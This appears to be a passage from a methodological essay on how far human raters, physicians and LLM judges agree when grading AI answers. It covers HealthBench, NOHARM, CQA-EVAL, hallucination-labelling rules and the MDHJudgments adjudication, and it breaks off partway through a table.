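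Nearly all of this evidence is about written answers, but a rating is usually just a click, with no prose style to recognise and no text to paste. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) develops a detection method for multiple-choice tasks for this reason. People who use AI for writing may not use it for multiple-choice answers, though. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood the survey. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. The suspected AI users may have let a chatbot write their sentences and then clicked through the rest without reading.

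Crowdworkers who get their ratings of AI answers from a chatbot are a more dangerous problem than those who click carelessly. Careless clicking lowers agreement, so researchers can see that something is wrong. If several workers use the same chatbot, their agreement will go up, and an automated judge built on a similar model will appear to match human opinion very well. A qualification test might make this worse, since a worker with a good chatbot is likely to pass.

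## How far physicians agree when they grade AI health answers

Even raters who know the subject can disagree. Much of the evidence on how often physicians disagree comes from HealthBench, a test of AI systems on health questions that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

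### From a criterion to a score

HealthBench grades answers against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, rather than marking a whole answer right or wrong. Some criteria describe what an answer should contain and others what it should avoid, and each is worth between −10 and +10 points. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many, including one about sending people to emergency care.

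Here is an invented example. A user writes that her father has had pressure in his chest for an hour. One criterion for this conversation is "explains that the pain may come from the heart", worth 4 points. Another is "suggests waiting until tomorrow", worth −8. A consensus criterion, "clearly directs the user to emergency care", is worth 10. The AI system replies:

> Pressure in the chest can come from the heart. If it doesn't ease soon, take him to an emergency department.

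An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks the answer against one criterion at a time. This answer earns the 4 points for mentioning the heart and avoids the penalty. The emergency criterion is harder to judge, because one physician might accept the answer for naming the emergency department, while another might reject it because an hour of chest pressure is already an emergency. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, so the answer gets 14/14 (100%) if it meets the emergency criterion and 4/14 (29%) if it doesn't.

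To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same met-or-not-met decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these decisions in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one AI answer with one criterion. In 94.1% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a decision.

The physicians graded only the consensus criteria, which are a small part of the benchmark. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Only 15% of the 41,180 criteria were consensus criteria. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the other 85%.

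### How often physicians disagree

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 30% for all seven themes. It was highest for criteria about whether the AI system asked for missing information, at 30.0%. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 19.2% for hedging, meaning how the answer handles uncertainty.

This agreement is weaker than it may sound, because the physicians marked 77% of cases "met", and two people who did so at random would agree 65% of the time. HealthBench's own measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". F1 is another name for the per-label agreement that Kowalska and colleagues calculated for the dog examiners.

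Macro F1 has a simple relationship to kappa. Suppose two raters disagree on a share d of the cases, and each marks a share p as "met". Then:

F1(met) = 1 − d / 2p

F1(not met) = 1 − d / 2(1 − p)

Macro F1 = 1 − d / 4p(1 − p)

κ = 1 − d / 2p(1 − p)

Macro F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2, so chance agreement gives 0.5, not 0. Across HealthBench's themes, macro F1 between physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, which corresponds to kappas of about 0.14 to 0.46. Even the highest is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

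Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explains 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the criterion explains another 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% of the variation as noise in judgement, which seems too high. Their statistical model has no term for the answer, so this share also includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. A rough correction counts "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. The variance between two physicians on the same case then averages half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 60% of the variation, and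 real differences between answers account for a little over 20%. That is still a lot of disagreement, though physicians also disagree when they diagnose patients. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time for borderline cases.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Arora and colleagues reported a macro F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and individual physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open-weight judge Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, and physicians compared with each other scored 0.672. By this measure, GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B both agreed with individual physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other.

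Disagreement between physicians limits how high any judge can score, but that limit is well above the judge's 0.709, so it doesn't explain the score, as Borgohain and Mariathas think it probably does. In 100 cases with roughly HealthBench's proportions and two physicians each, both physicians would say "met" on 66, both would say "not met" on 12, and they would split on 22. On a split case, a judge will match one physician and contradict the other.

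| Compared with individual physicians | Percentage agreement | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that marks everything "met" | 77% | 0.44 |
| The other physician | 78% | 0.69 |
| Judge that matches every unanimous case and marks splits "met" | 89% | 0.81 |
| Judge that matches every unanimous case and marks splits "not met" | 89% | 0.87 |

A judge that got every unanimous case right would score at least 0.81. GPT-4.1 must therefore be contradicting both physicians on some cases where they agree, so disagreement between physicians can't explain all of its errors.

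The first row also shows why agreement on its own is poor evidence of accuracy. A judge that marks everything "met" agrees with physicians 77% of the time, almost as often as they agree with each other. This judge would score poorly on macro F1, but the problem is more general. Suppose every case has one right label and physicians make mistakes independently. Agreement of 78% then means that each physician is wrong about 13% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them 87% of the time. A judge that agreed with them only 78% of the time would also be wrong about 13% of the time. If physicians and the judge share a misconception, as the three raters did about Fleming, the judge could be less accurate than this and still agree just as often.

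Two judges can agree with physicians about equally well and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* compared its judge's scores for one model, gpt-oss-120b, with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Its judge's scores were 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria but higher on the full HealthBench benchmark, where it scored the model higher at low reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported at high effort. *MeditronFO* decided not to compare its scores with published HealthBench results.

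### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly could miss a dangerous mistake if nobody had thought to write a criterion for it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They copied AI answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had a language model insert one clinical error into each copy, choosing from 13 types, without seeing the criteria. They then scored the original and altered answers in the same way.

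The most common result was a tie between the original answer and the altered one. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score practically unchanged. The original won 59.9% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two other judges gave broadly similar results on a related set of answers, so the problem is probably due more to gaps in the criteria than to GPT-4.1. Criteria written for a particular question did better than generic ones (61% against 54%), but only when they mentioned the specific fact altered by the error.

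Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, looked at 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers. All the reviewers thought that errors in doses and numerical thresholds could change treatment, yet these were among the errors that HealthBench's criteria caught least often. One weakness is that nobody had checked the original answers, so some may already have contained errors.

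More careful work by physicians doesn't necessarily fix this. OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional uses conversations with clinicians, and at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). But it averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench questions that Farrow and colleagues used. Its scores separated the original answers from the altered ones hardly better than chance.

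### Professionals comparing work blind

Perhaps experts would agree more if they only had to choose the better of two pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, used such comparisons for 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Experienced professionals completed the tasks, and others in the same occupation compared their work with unlabelled AI versions. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

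A grader's verdict counts as 1 for the AI version, 0 for the human version and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of:

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders score 1 if they choose the same version, 0 if they choose opposite versions, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. The human experts averaged 70.8% agreement with each other, and an automated grader averaged 65.7% agreement with them. A grader who tossed a coin would score 50%, so the experts beat chance by about 21 points and the automated grader by about 16. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader as only 5% below the human graders, but its margin over chance is about a quarter smaller than the experts'.

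Patwardhan and colleagues explain that kappa and alpha apply less directly to ordered scores, though Krippendorff's alpha has a version for them. A figure corrected for chance agreement would have been useful here.

Agreement also varied with the AI system and was highest for the weaker models, whose output was easier to tell from a professional's work. The GPT-5-based automated grader did worst on the output of strong OpenAI models, possibly because of a bias towards output like its own.

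How far physicians agree also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians applied the same criteria to answers from 23 model runs. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, fell below 0.6 in 5.3% to 6.5% of cases for the three models on which they agreed best, but in 28.6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6. Human agreement measured on one set of models may therefore be a poor standard for a judge that rates newer ones.

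GDPval's graders could also consider layout and style, so two accountants might prefer different spreadsheets while agreeing completely about which numbers are right.

### Is disagreement error?

Researchers handle these conflicting labels in two ways, according to *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). Some try to resolve the variation, for example by taking a majority vote or dropping the items on which raters disagree. Others keep it because they think several labels can be reasonable. Plank favors keeping it, but accepts that raters make mistakes and that a single right answer makes sense for questions like "What is the capital of Italy?"

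There is a good case for majority voting when the question is factual. A dose is either within the safe range or not, and if one of five physicians misreads it, the other four should outvote the mistake. But HealthBench usually has too few raters for this, since two physicians who disagree have no majority. I think dropping the contested items is worse, because they are likely to include the borderline answers on which a judge most needs testing.

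Physicians had separately tagged many HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer. Carelessness should affect all three groups about equally, so the higher rate looks more like physicians filling the gaps in different ways. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread slides of borderline breast tissue repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

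Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) make the second camp's argument more precise in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Raters usually must pick one label even if they think two are reasonable (a forced choice). The alternative is a response set, in which they tick every label they could defend.

Suppose two hypothetical groups of 100 physicians judge whether the answer about chest pressure "clearly directs the user to emergency care". In group A, 30 physicians think either label is defensible, and when they have to choose, 15 pick each label.

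| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "met" is defensible | 50 | 65 |
| Only "not met" is defensible | 20 | 35 |
| Both are defensible | 30 | 0 |
| Forced choice: "met" / "not met" | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 |
| Response sets: accept "met" / accept "not met" | 80 / 50 | 65 / 35 |

The groups make the same forced choices but hold different opinions. Suppose a hospital wants to block any answer that at least half of physicians could justify marking as a failure. It should block this one if its physicians are like group A and allow it if they are like group B, but it can't tell from the forced choices which group they resemble. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the options cover every combination of labels, for instance by including a clearly defined "maybe" for cases where both labels are reasonable.

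This also affects which automated judge looks best, because a judge may resolve the doubtful cases differently from people. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets, which include every rating a person would accept. However, Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices, so they tested a range of assumptions about what else those people would have accepted. The 31% is therefore a possible worst case rather than a typical result.

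Guerdan and colleagues seem right about criteria such as "clearly directs", which can be read two ways. Their argument is much weaker for criteria about a dose, where a "maybe" option could tempt raters not to look up the answer. Collecting response sets for a small part of a dataset would show, with little extra work, which kind of disagreement the dataset contains. In their simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked nearly as well as collecting response sets for every item.

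### Rating harm instead of correctness

Whether an answer is true is a separate question from whether following it would hurt someone. Many of the reviewers in Farrow and colleagues' study thought a fabricated citation, though false, wouldn't change a patient's treatment. An answer can also be dangerous even if everything in it is true, because it leaves out an urgent test.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark around harm. They started with 100 cases based on real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Language models suggested things a doctor might do in each case, both sensible and foolish, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 possible actions. A panel of 29 physicians then rated the actions. Three of them judged each one, without seeing each other's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9:

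| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the AI system gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | Doctors should do this | Mild, moderate or severe harm from leaving it out |
| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2, 1 | Doctors should not do this | Mild, moderate or severe harm from recommending it |

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. A stronger AI answer recommends putting the dose on hold and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. A weaker one recommends giving the dose more slowly, with protective drugs, and includes a warning that a second reaction could be worse. The warning is true, but the recommendation is the problem, and a rater checking the answer's statements one by one might miss it.

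On appropriate and inappropriate actions, the panel's three ratings fell within 2 points of each other 95.5% of the time. This is a generous definition of agreement, because it includes ratings of 7, 8 and 9, where one physician expects mild harm from leaving the action out and another expects severe harm. The figure is mainly evidence that the panel agreed on what a doctor should do, and weaker evidence that they agreed on how much harm a mistake would cause.

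Wu and colleagues counted harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it down a level. A single dissenting physician can therefore turn a severe error into a moderate one, which reduces its weight in the benchmark's main score from 24 to 8. The rule makes false alarms about severe harm less likely, but it also downgrades severe harm that only two of the three recognised. Even under this rule, the AI systems' advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because of what it left out. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases.

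NOHARM also has an automated judge, which agrees with physicians slightly better than they agree with each other (average weighted kappa of 0.804 against 0.784). Both kappas are far higher than those for HealthBench, probably in part because the task is easier. The judge and the physicians only had to decide whether an answer fully covered, partly covered or omitted each action on the list. The panel had already rated the harms, so if its three physicians had misjudged a drug's danger, the judge's scores would contain the same mistake whenever it matched the action correctly.

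## Rating a whole answer or rating it sentence by sentence

Physicians who notice the same mistake in a long answer may still rate the answer differently, because they have to decide how much the mistake matters to the whole. They don't have to decide this when they rate one sentence at a time. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rating by sentence also makes physicians agree more. Agreement on correctness rose, at least on the measure it used, but agreement on relevance fell by more than half.

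### The same answers in two formats

Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had asked through K Health, a health app. Each came with an answer from doctors, and the researchers added one from GPT-4 and one from Llama-3.1-405B, both now well out of date. They hired six physicians with at least three years of experience in patient care through the freelancing site Upwork, at $25 an hour. Three of the physicians rated each of the 300 answers.

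The physicians rated three qualities on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree": whether the answer was correct (fit current medical knowledge), whether it was relevant (addressed the patient's question), and whether it told the patient about risks and contraindications. In the whole-answer format, they gave the entire answer one rating per quality. In the sentence format, they saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated only that sentence, repeating this for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. These sentences usually covered most of the text.

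The physicians rated the same answers in both formats, alternating between blocks of whole answers and blocks of sentences, with the questions in random order. They may have remembered some of their earlier ratings, but each format came first for roughly half of the answers.

Before measuring agreement, the researchers reduced the five-point scale to three labels and combined each physician's sentence ratings into one rating for the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was rated incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was rated relevant, and as disclosing risks if any sentence was rated as doing so.

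| Agreement between physicians | Whole answer | Separate sentences | Sentences combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Disclosure of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

These are values of Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing at random would use every label equally often:

κ = (Aₒ − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

Aₒ is again the observed agreement, and q is the number of labels. With two labels, this is the adjusted kappa that Kowalska and colleagues discuss, which stays high even when nearly every item gets the same label.

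That is a problem for the correctness figures, because the average correctness scores in the sentence format were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. A Randolph's kappa of 0.88 on two labels means that pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 94% of the time. If 5% of their verdicts were "incorrect", Fleiss' kappa would be only 0.37, and if 4% were, it would be 0.22. A similar estimate for the whole-answer ratings is between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how many of the lower ratings were neutral. The physicians may have agreed so well on sentences mainly because they found almost no errors, and the sentence format may have had no advantage by Fleiss' kappa, the more usual measure.

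The result is clearer for relevance, where physicians gave the same label 81% of the time for whole answers and only 55% of the time for sentences.

### Why smaller units suit some questions better

One patient in the study asked what causes ringworm. The doctors' answer has four sentences, which cover the cause (fungi), the appearance of the rash, how ringworm spreads and how doctors treat it. A physician can check whether each sentence is true without considering the others.

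Relevance is harder to judge sentence by sentence. The patient didn't ask about treatment, but someone who asks about ringworm may well have it. A physician rating the whole answer can see that it answers the question, but one rating each sentence has to decide whether the sentence about treatment is relevant, and could reasonably say yes or no. Bologna and colleagues also define a relevant answer partly as one that addresses all the concerns in the question, which few single sentences could do.

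How well an answer covers risks is hard to rate because the most important warning may be missing, leaving no sentence to highlight. The physicians have to think of everything the answer should have said, and they disagreed a lot in both formats. Bologna and colleagues suggest giving raters a checklist of risks. This may well help, since physicians agreed fairly well when they worked from NOHARM's list of actions.

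The researchers think this is because small units help when a rater can compare one piece of text with a known fact. This fits with *LongEval*, which had earlier found that smaller units improved agreement on whether summaries were faithful to their sources. But some factual errors appear only when sentences are read together. Suppose an answer says "take two tablets every four hours" and later "never take more than six tablets a day". Either instruction might be safe alone, but a patient who follows the first around the clock will take 12 tablets a day.

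At the end of the study, the physicians re-rated six answers they had rated at the beginning. They repeated their correctness ratings 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% of the time for sentences. They repeated their risk ratings 47% of the time for whole answers and 67% of the time for sentences. Six answers are too few to establish much, but there was no sign that rating sentence by sentence made their correctness ratings more consistent.

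### Doctors' answers and models' answers

The format also changed which answers looked best. In this table, 1 is a perfect score:

| Average score | GPT-4 | Llama | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answer | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correctness, sentences | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Relevance, whole answer | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Relevance, sentences | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Risks, whole answer | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
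| Risks, sentences | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The physicians rated the doctors' answers as clearly less accurate than both models' when they judged whole answers, but slightly more accurate when they judged each sentence. Bologna and colleagues think the physicians marked the doctors' answers down for being short and plain, and that judging one sentence at a time helped them separate accuracy from presentation.

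Length alone probably can't explain this. GPT-4's answers averaged 124 tokens (words or pieces of words), not much more than the doctors' 106, while Llama's averaged 170. Yet the two models had nearly identical whole-answer scores for correctness. Style is a more plausible explanation. The physicians rating the answers may also have penalised the doctors for leaving things out, which they could do only when rating a whole answer. By the study's definition, an omission shouldn't count against correctness, but the raters' impression of an answer's completeness may have influenced their correctness score (a halo effect).

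Nobody checked the answers against an outside standard, so we can't tell from the study which scores are closer to the truth. For correctness, the sentence scores seem more believable, since a team of doctors had prepared those answers as references. A whole-answer rating can also hide an error that the rater noticed but thought minor. For relevance, the doctors' answers ranked last in both formats.

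### The cost of rating sentences

Physicians took an average of 239 seconds to rate an answer as a whole and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. At $25 an hour, that costs about $1.66 and $3.19 per answer for each physician, or roughly $1,500 and $2,900 for three physicians to rate all 300 answers. The physicians found the sentence format harder and more mentally demanding but less frustrating, and they felt slightly more successful at it. Their confidence in their ratings was practically the same in both formats.

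To save money, Bologna and colleagues recommend rating only three sentences per answer, which takes about as long as rating the answer as a whole. Scores based on three sentences had a correlation of more than 0.8 with scores based on six, but this is partly because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the sentences' ratings were unrelated to each other, the average of three would correlate with the average of all six at about 0.71.

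Rating a sample of each answer's sentences may be good enough for comparing systems over hundreds of answers, but it is a poor way to check whether a particular answer is safe. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer is wrong, a rater who checks three at random will miss it half the time.

The researchers also recommend rating sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance, and trying out the instructions on a few raters first. To rank systems, they generally prefer sentence ratings because these seem less affected by presentation. They don't claim to have found a reliable way to rate disclosure of risks. They also tested GPT-4o as an automated judge. Sentence-level instructions did not consistently bring its ratings closer to the physicians' ratings, but it agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

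### Why published agreement runs from 0.17 to 0.92

Agreement varies so much between studies partly because some ask raters to judge a whole answer and others ask them to judge each sentence. Raters in different studies were often doing very different tasks, so a higher published figure doesn't necessarily mean that the raters were better.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports one of the lowest figures. AI systems proposed research questions in astronomy using papers from before a cutoff date. A non-expert and a professional annotation team then read abstracts of later papers and labeled 90 of the questions as answered, partly addressed, posed by other scientists but still open, or not addressed. Like hallucination labeling, this task required comparing a text with sources.

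In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one error into each of a set of correct answers and summaries. Raters labeled each error as a wrong name, a wrong relationship, or an entirely unsupported statement. They chose a null label if the text was ungrammatical or contained no clear error.

The other two studies used mistakes that AI systems had made on their own. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) labelled 4,000 Arabic answers on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split 18 AI-written biographies into 786 single facts and had three students judge whether established knowledge supported each one.

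| | Mao | Abdaljalil and colleagues | Bekhouche and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | AI-written research question | Short text with one alteration | Whole answer | Single fact |
| Number of labels | 4 | 4, including null | 2 | 2 |
| Source of errors | None to find | Inserted by a language model | The AI system's own mistakes | The AI systems' own mistakes |
| Evidence | Abstracts of later papers | The unaltered text | Verified answer and reference works | The whole web |
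| Independent ratings | Yes | Yes | No, reviewers checked existing labels | Yes |
| Agreement | 0.17 (Cohen) | 0.83 in English (Cohen) | 0.92 (Cohen) | 0.77 (Fleiss) |

The kappa of 0.92 is the hardest to compare with the others because it measures agreement between an expert's labels and the verdicts of reviewers who had seen those labels. One expert in each subject labelled the answers, and two research assistants then reviewed the completed records. If a reviewer trusts the expert or reads too quickly, the label stays and counts as agreement. The figure means that the reviewers objected to about 4% of the labels, which is decent evidence that the experts made few obvious mistakes. It doesn't show how often a second expert would have chosen the same labels without seeing them. The reviewers could have tested this by labelling a few hundred answers blind.

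Abdaljalil and colleagues' raters worked independently, but they had the correct text beside the altered one, so finding the error was mostly a matter of spotting the difference. Their kappa therefore mainly measures whether they classified the difference in the same way. Someone reading an ordinary chatbot answer has no correct version to compare it with. Even with the correct text available, agreement fell to 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi. The language model made more grammatical mistakes in Turkish and Hindi, which may have given raters more borderline texts to accept or reject.

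Finer labels can lower agreement too. Bekhouche and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination at all, 0.86 for five broad types of error, and 0.80 for 22 specific ones. The clarity of the labels probably matters more than their number, though. In *VISTA*, by Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), three linguistics students sorted claims from AI conversations into five categories with an alpha of 0.83. Mao's raters had only four labels for what became of a question, as well as worked examples and a step-by-step procedure, but they gave the same label less than half the time. It is hard to tell from an abstract whether a later paper has "substantially" answered a question or only made important progress on it.

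Even the names of the labels can affect the result. Mao tested this with an automated judge, GPT-4.1, by replacing the names with neutral codes and keeping the definitions word for word. The judge's new judgments agreed with its old ones at a kappa of only 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when Mao repeated the original instructions. The judge evidently relied partly on the meaning of the names, and people may well do the same.

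Zhao and colleagues' setup is closest to ordinary fact-checking. All three students agreed on 685 of the 786 facts. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the disagreements, they attributed only 24% to rater error. Most of the rest came from ambiguous statements or differences in interpretation and strictness. One disputed fact was that *City of Men* is a TV series, which is true, but there is also a film of that name. Another was that Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt". Some raters accepted this because he had defended Egypt against its enemies, while others thought defending a country wasn't the same as making it stable. Rating smaller units with access to the whole web doesn't remove this kind of disagreement.

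How far agreement exceeds chance also depends on how common errors are. Pairs of Zhao and colleagues' student raters agreed about 91% of the time, slightly less often than Bologna and colleagues' physicians did when rating whether sentences were correct. But the published figures suggest that about 24% of the students' labels were "unsupported", so their agreement was much further above chance than the physicians'.

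Percentage agreement depends heavily on the size of the unit being rated. Suppose each answer makes ten true claims, and two raters each wrongly flag 2% of the claims at random. They will disagree on about 4% of claims. But if one flagged claim is enough to fail a whole answer, each rater will fail about 18% of the answers, and they will disagree on about 30%. Kappa would be about zero in both cases, because the raters' flags coincide only by chance.

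When an answer is split into claims, raters may also disagree about what the claims are. Lewis and colleagues let raters add, edit and delete claims, and on average, 75% of the claims listed by either of two raters appeared on both lists. The alpha of 0.83 covers only the matched claims, so it leaves out disagreement about which claims to judge.

### One answer under two rules

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines how much hallucination labels depend on a single written rule. The researchers used 900 answers from three small models to short factual questions, each with a brief reference answer. They told human raters to label a detail that was not in the reference answer as a hallucination only if it was false.

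Many automated scoring methods apply a stricter rule, under which anything the reference answer doesn't support is a hallucination. If R is the reference answer and c is any claim in the AI system's answer, the two rules are:

Support rule: hallucination if, for some c, R ⊭ c

Truth rule: hallucination if, for some c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false

R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts the claim, and R ⊭ c means only that the reference doesn't back it up.

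Suppose the question is "Who discovered penicillin?" and the reference answer is "Alexander Fleming". An AI system replies, "Alexander Fleming, in 1928, at St Mary's Hospital in London."

| Claim | In the reference answer? | True? | Support rule | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| It happened in 1928 | No | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| It happened at St Mary's Hospital | No | Yes | Fail | Pass |
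| **Whole answer** | | | **Hallucination** | **No hallucination** |

If the system had added that Fleming won the Nobel Prize alone, the answer would fail under both rules. The answer "A scientist in London" would pass under the truth rule because it contains nothing false, even though it is useless to the person asking. Valjakka and colleagues deliberately keep hallucination separate from an answer's general quality.

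Two people who labelled 300 of the answers under the truth rule agreed on 271 of them, for a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then had an automated judge, GPT-5-mini, label all 900 answers under each rule. Because longer instructions alone might have changed the labels, the researchers wrote short and long instructions for each rule. Changing the rule altered 30% of the labels with short instructions and 34% with long ones. Lengthening the instructions under the truth rule altered only 4%.

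With the short instructions, the judge found hallucinations in 73% of the answers under the support rule and 44% under the truth rule. The person who labelled all 900 found them in 45%. Extra detail in the answers accounts for much of the difference. Removing such detail from a set of answers lowered the share of acceptable answers that the judge flagged under the support rule from 53% to 23%.

A written rule can still be interpreted differently. The human rater had accepted 147 of Mistral-7B's answers. Given the same instructions to apply the support rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of these, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 28. Claude seems to have applied the rule more loosely, and some people presumably would too. Valjakka and colleagues had people label only under the truth rule, so their experiment doesn't measure how much human labels would change under the support rule. Raters might even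 agree more under that rule, because they would never have to look anything up.

The better rule depends on what the labels are for. The support rule suits checking whether a citation backs a sentence, or judging a summary of a contract, where even a true addition from elsewhere could mislead the reader. For a general question with a two-word reference answer, it penalizes answers for including true details that the reference lacks.

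Lewis and colleagues took conversations from four existing benchmarks and compared the original human labels with those of their own raters. The two sets differed on 60 of 227 turns. In 52 of these, the original raters had accepted a turn that the new raters considered unverifiable. Thirty-four of the 52 contained a claim that the source document contradicted or didn't support, which the original raters had apparently missed. Going through each answer's claims one at a time may have helped the new raters notice these claims.

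The other 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. If an AI system says that its favourite painter is Claude Monet, no document can confirm or refute the claim. Lewis and colleagues' rules class such a turn as unverifiable, but the benchmarks' raters had accepted it. The two groups of raters used different definitions, so more careful reading would not have settled those 18 cases.

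## Errors that first readers miss in medical answers

Raters sometimes agree that an answer is fine only because none of them noticed the mistake in it. To measure how often this happens, Cecil and Freedman re-examined chatbot answers to medical questions more closely. By their count, a first rater catches about one error in five. That number depends on the judgement of later reviewers, who read other people's criticisms and may have accepted them too readily.

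### From chatbot answer to final label

The MDHJudgments dataset has 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Two fairly small open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 under instructions to insert a factual error, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often chatbots normally make mistakes.

A program split the answers at their line breaks into 4,377 sections, about eight per answer. Many of these were headings or other text with no medical claim. At least two people rated 1,741 of the sections with claims, and one person rated another 420. These first raters were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They scored the whole answer from 1 to 3, then went through it section by section, marking factual mistakes and misleading statements about certainty,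 risk or urgency. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew.

GPT-5 then checked the sections as an automated judge and gave a short reason for each verdict. It was told that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.

Two panels from Prolific adjudicated the candidate errors. One had 21 general practitioners, who were paid $130 an hour and answered from their own knowledge. The other had 156 people who had passed Prolific's fact-checking tests. They were paid about $30 an hour and had to find a trustworthy web page relevant to the claim. Most sections went to one person from each panel. The adjudicators first said whether the section contained a major error, a minor error or no error, or said that they would need to do research. They then read the comments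 left by the first raters or GPT-5, without knowing which came from a machine, and could change their answers.

One answer, for example, listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The medical expert saw nothing wrong at first. GPT-5 had commented that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually cause greasy stools, since the body absorbs fat higher up in the gut. The expert wrote "I was initially wrong" and changed the label to a major error.

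### How the 834 sections were chosen

Cecil and Freedman sent a section to adjudication only if there was some sign of a conflict or a missed error:

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First raters disagreed with each other | 402 |
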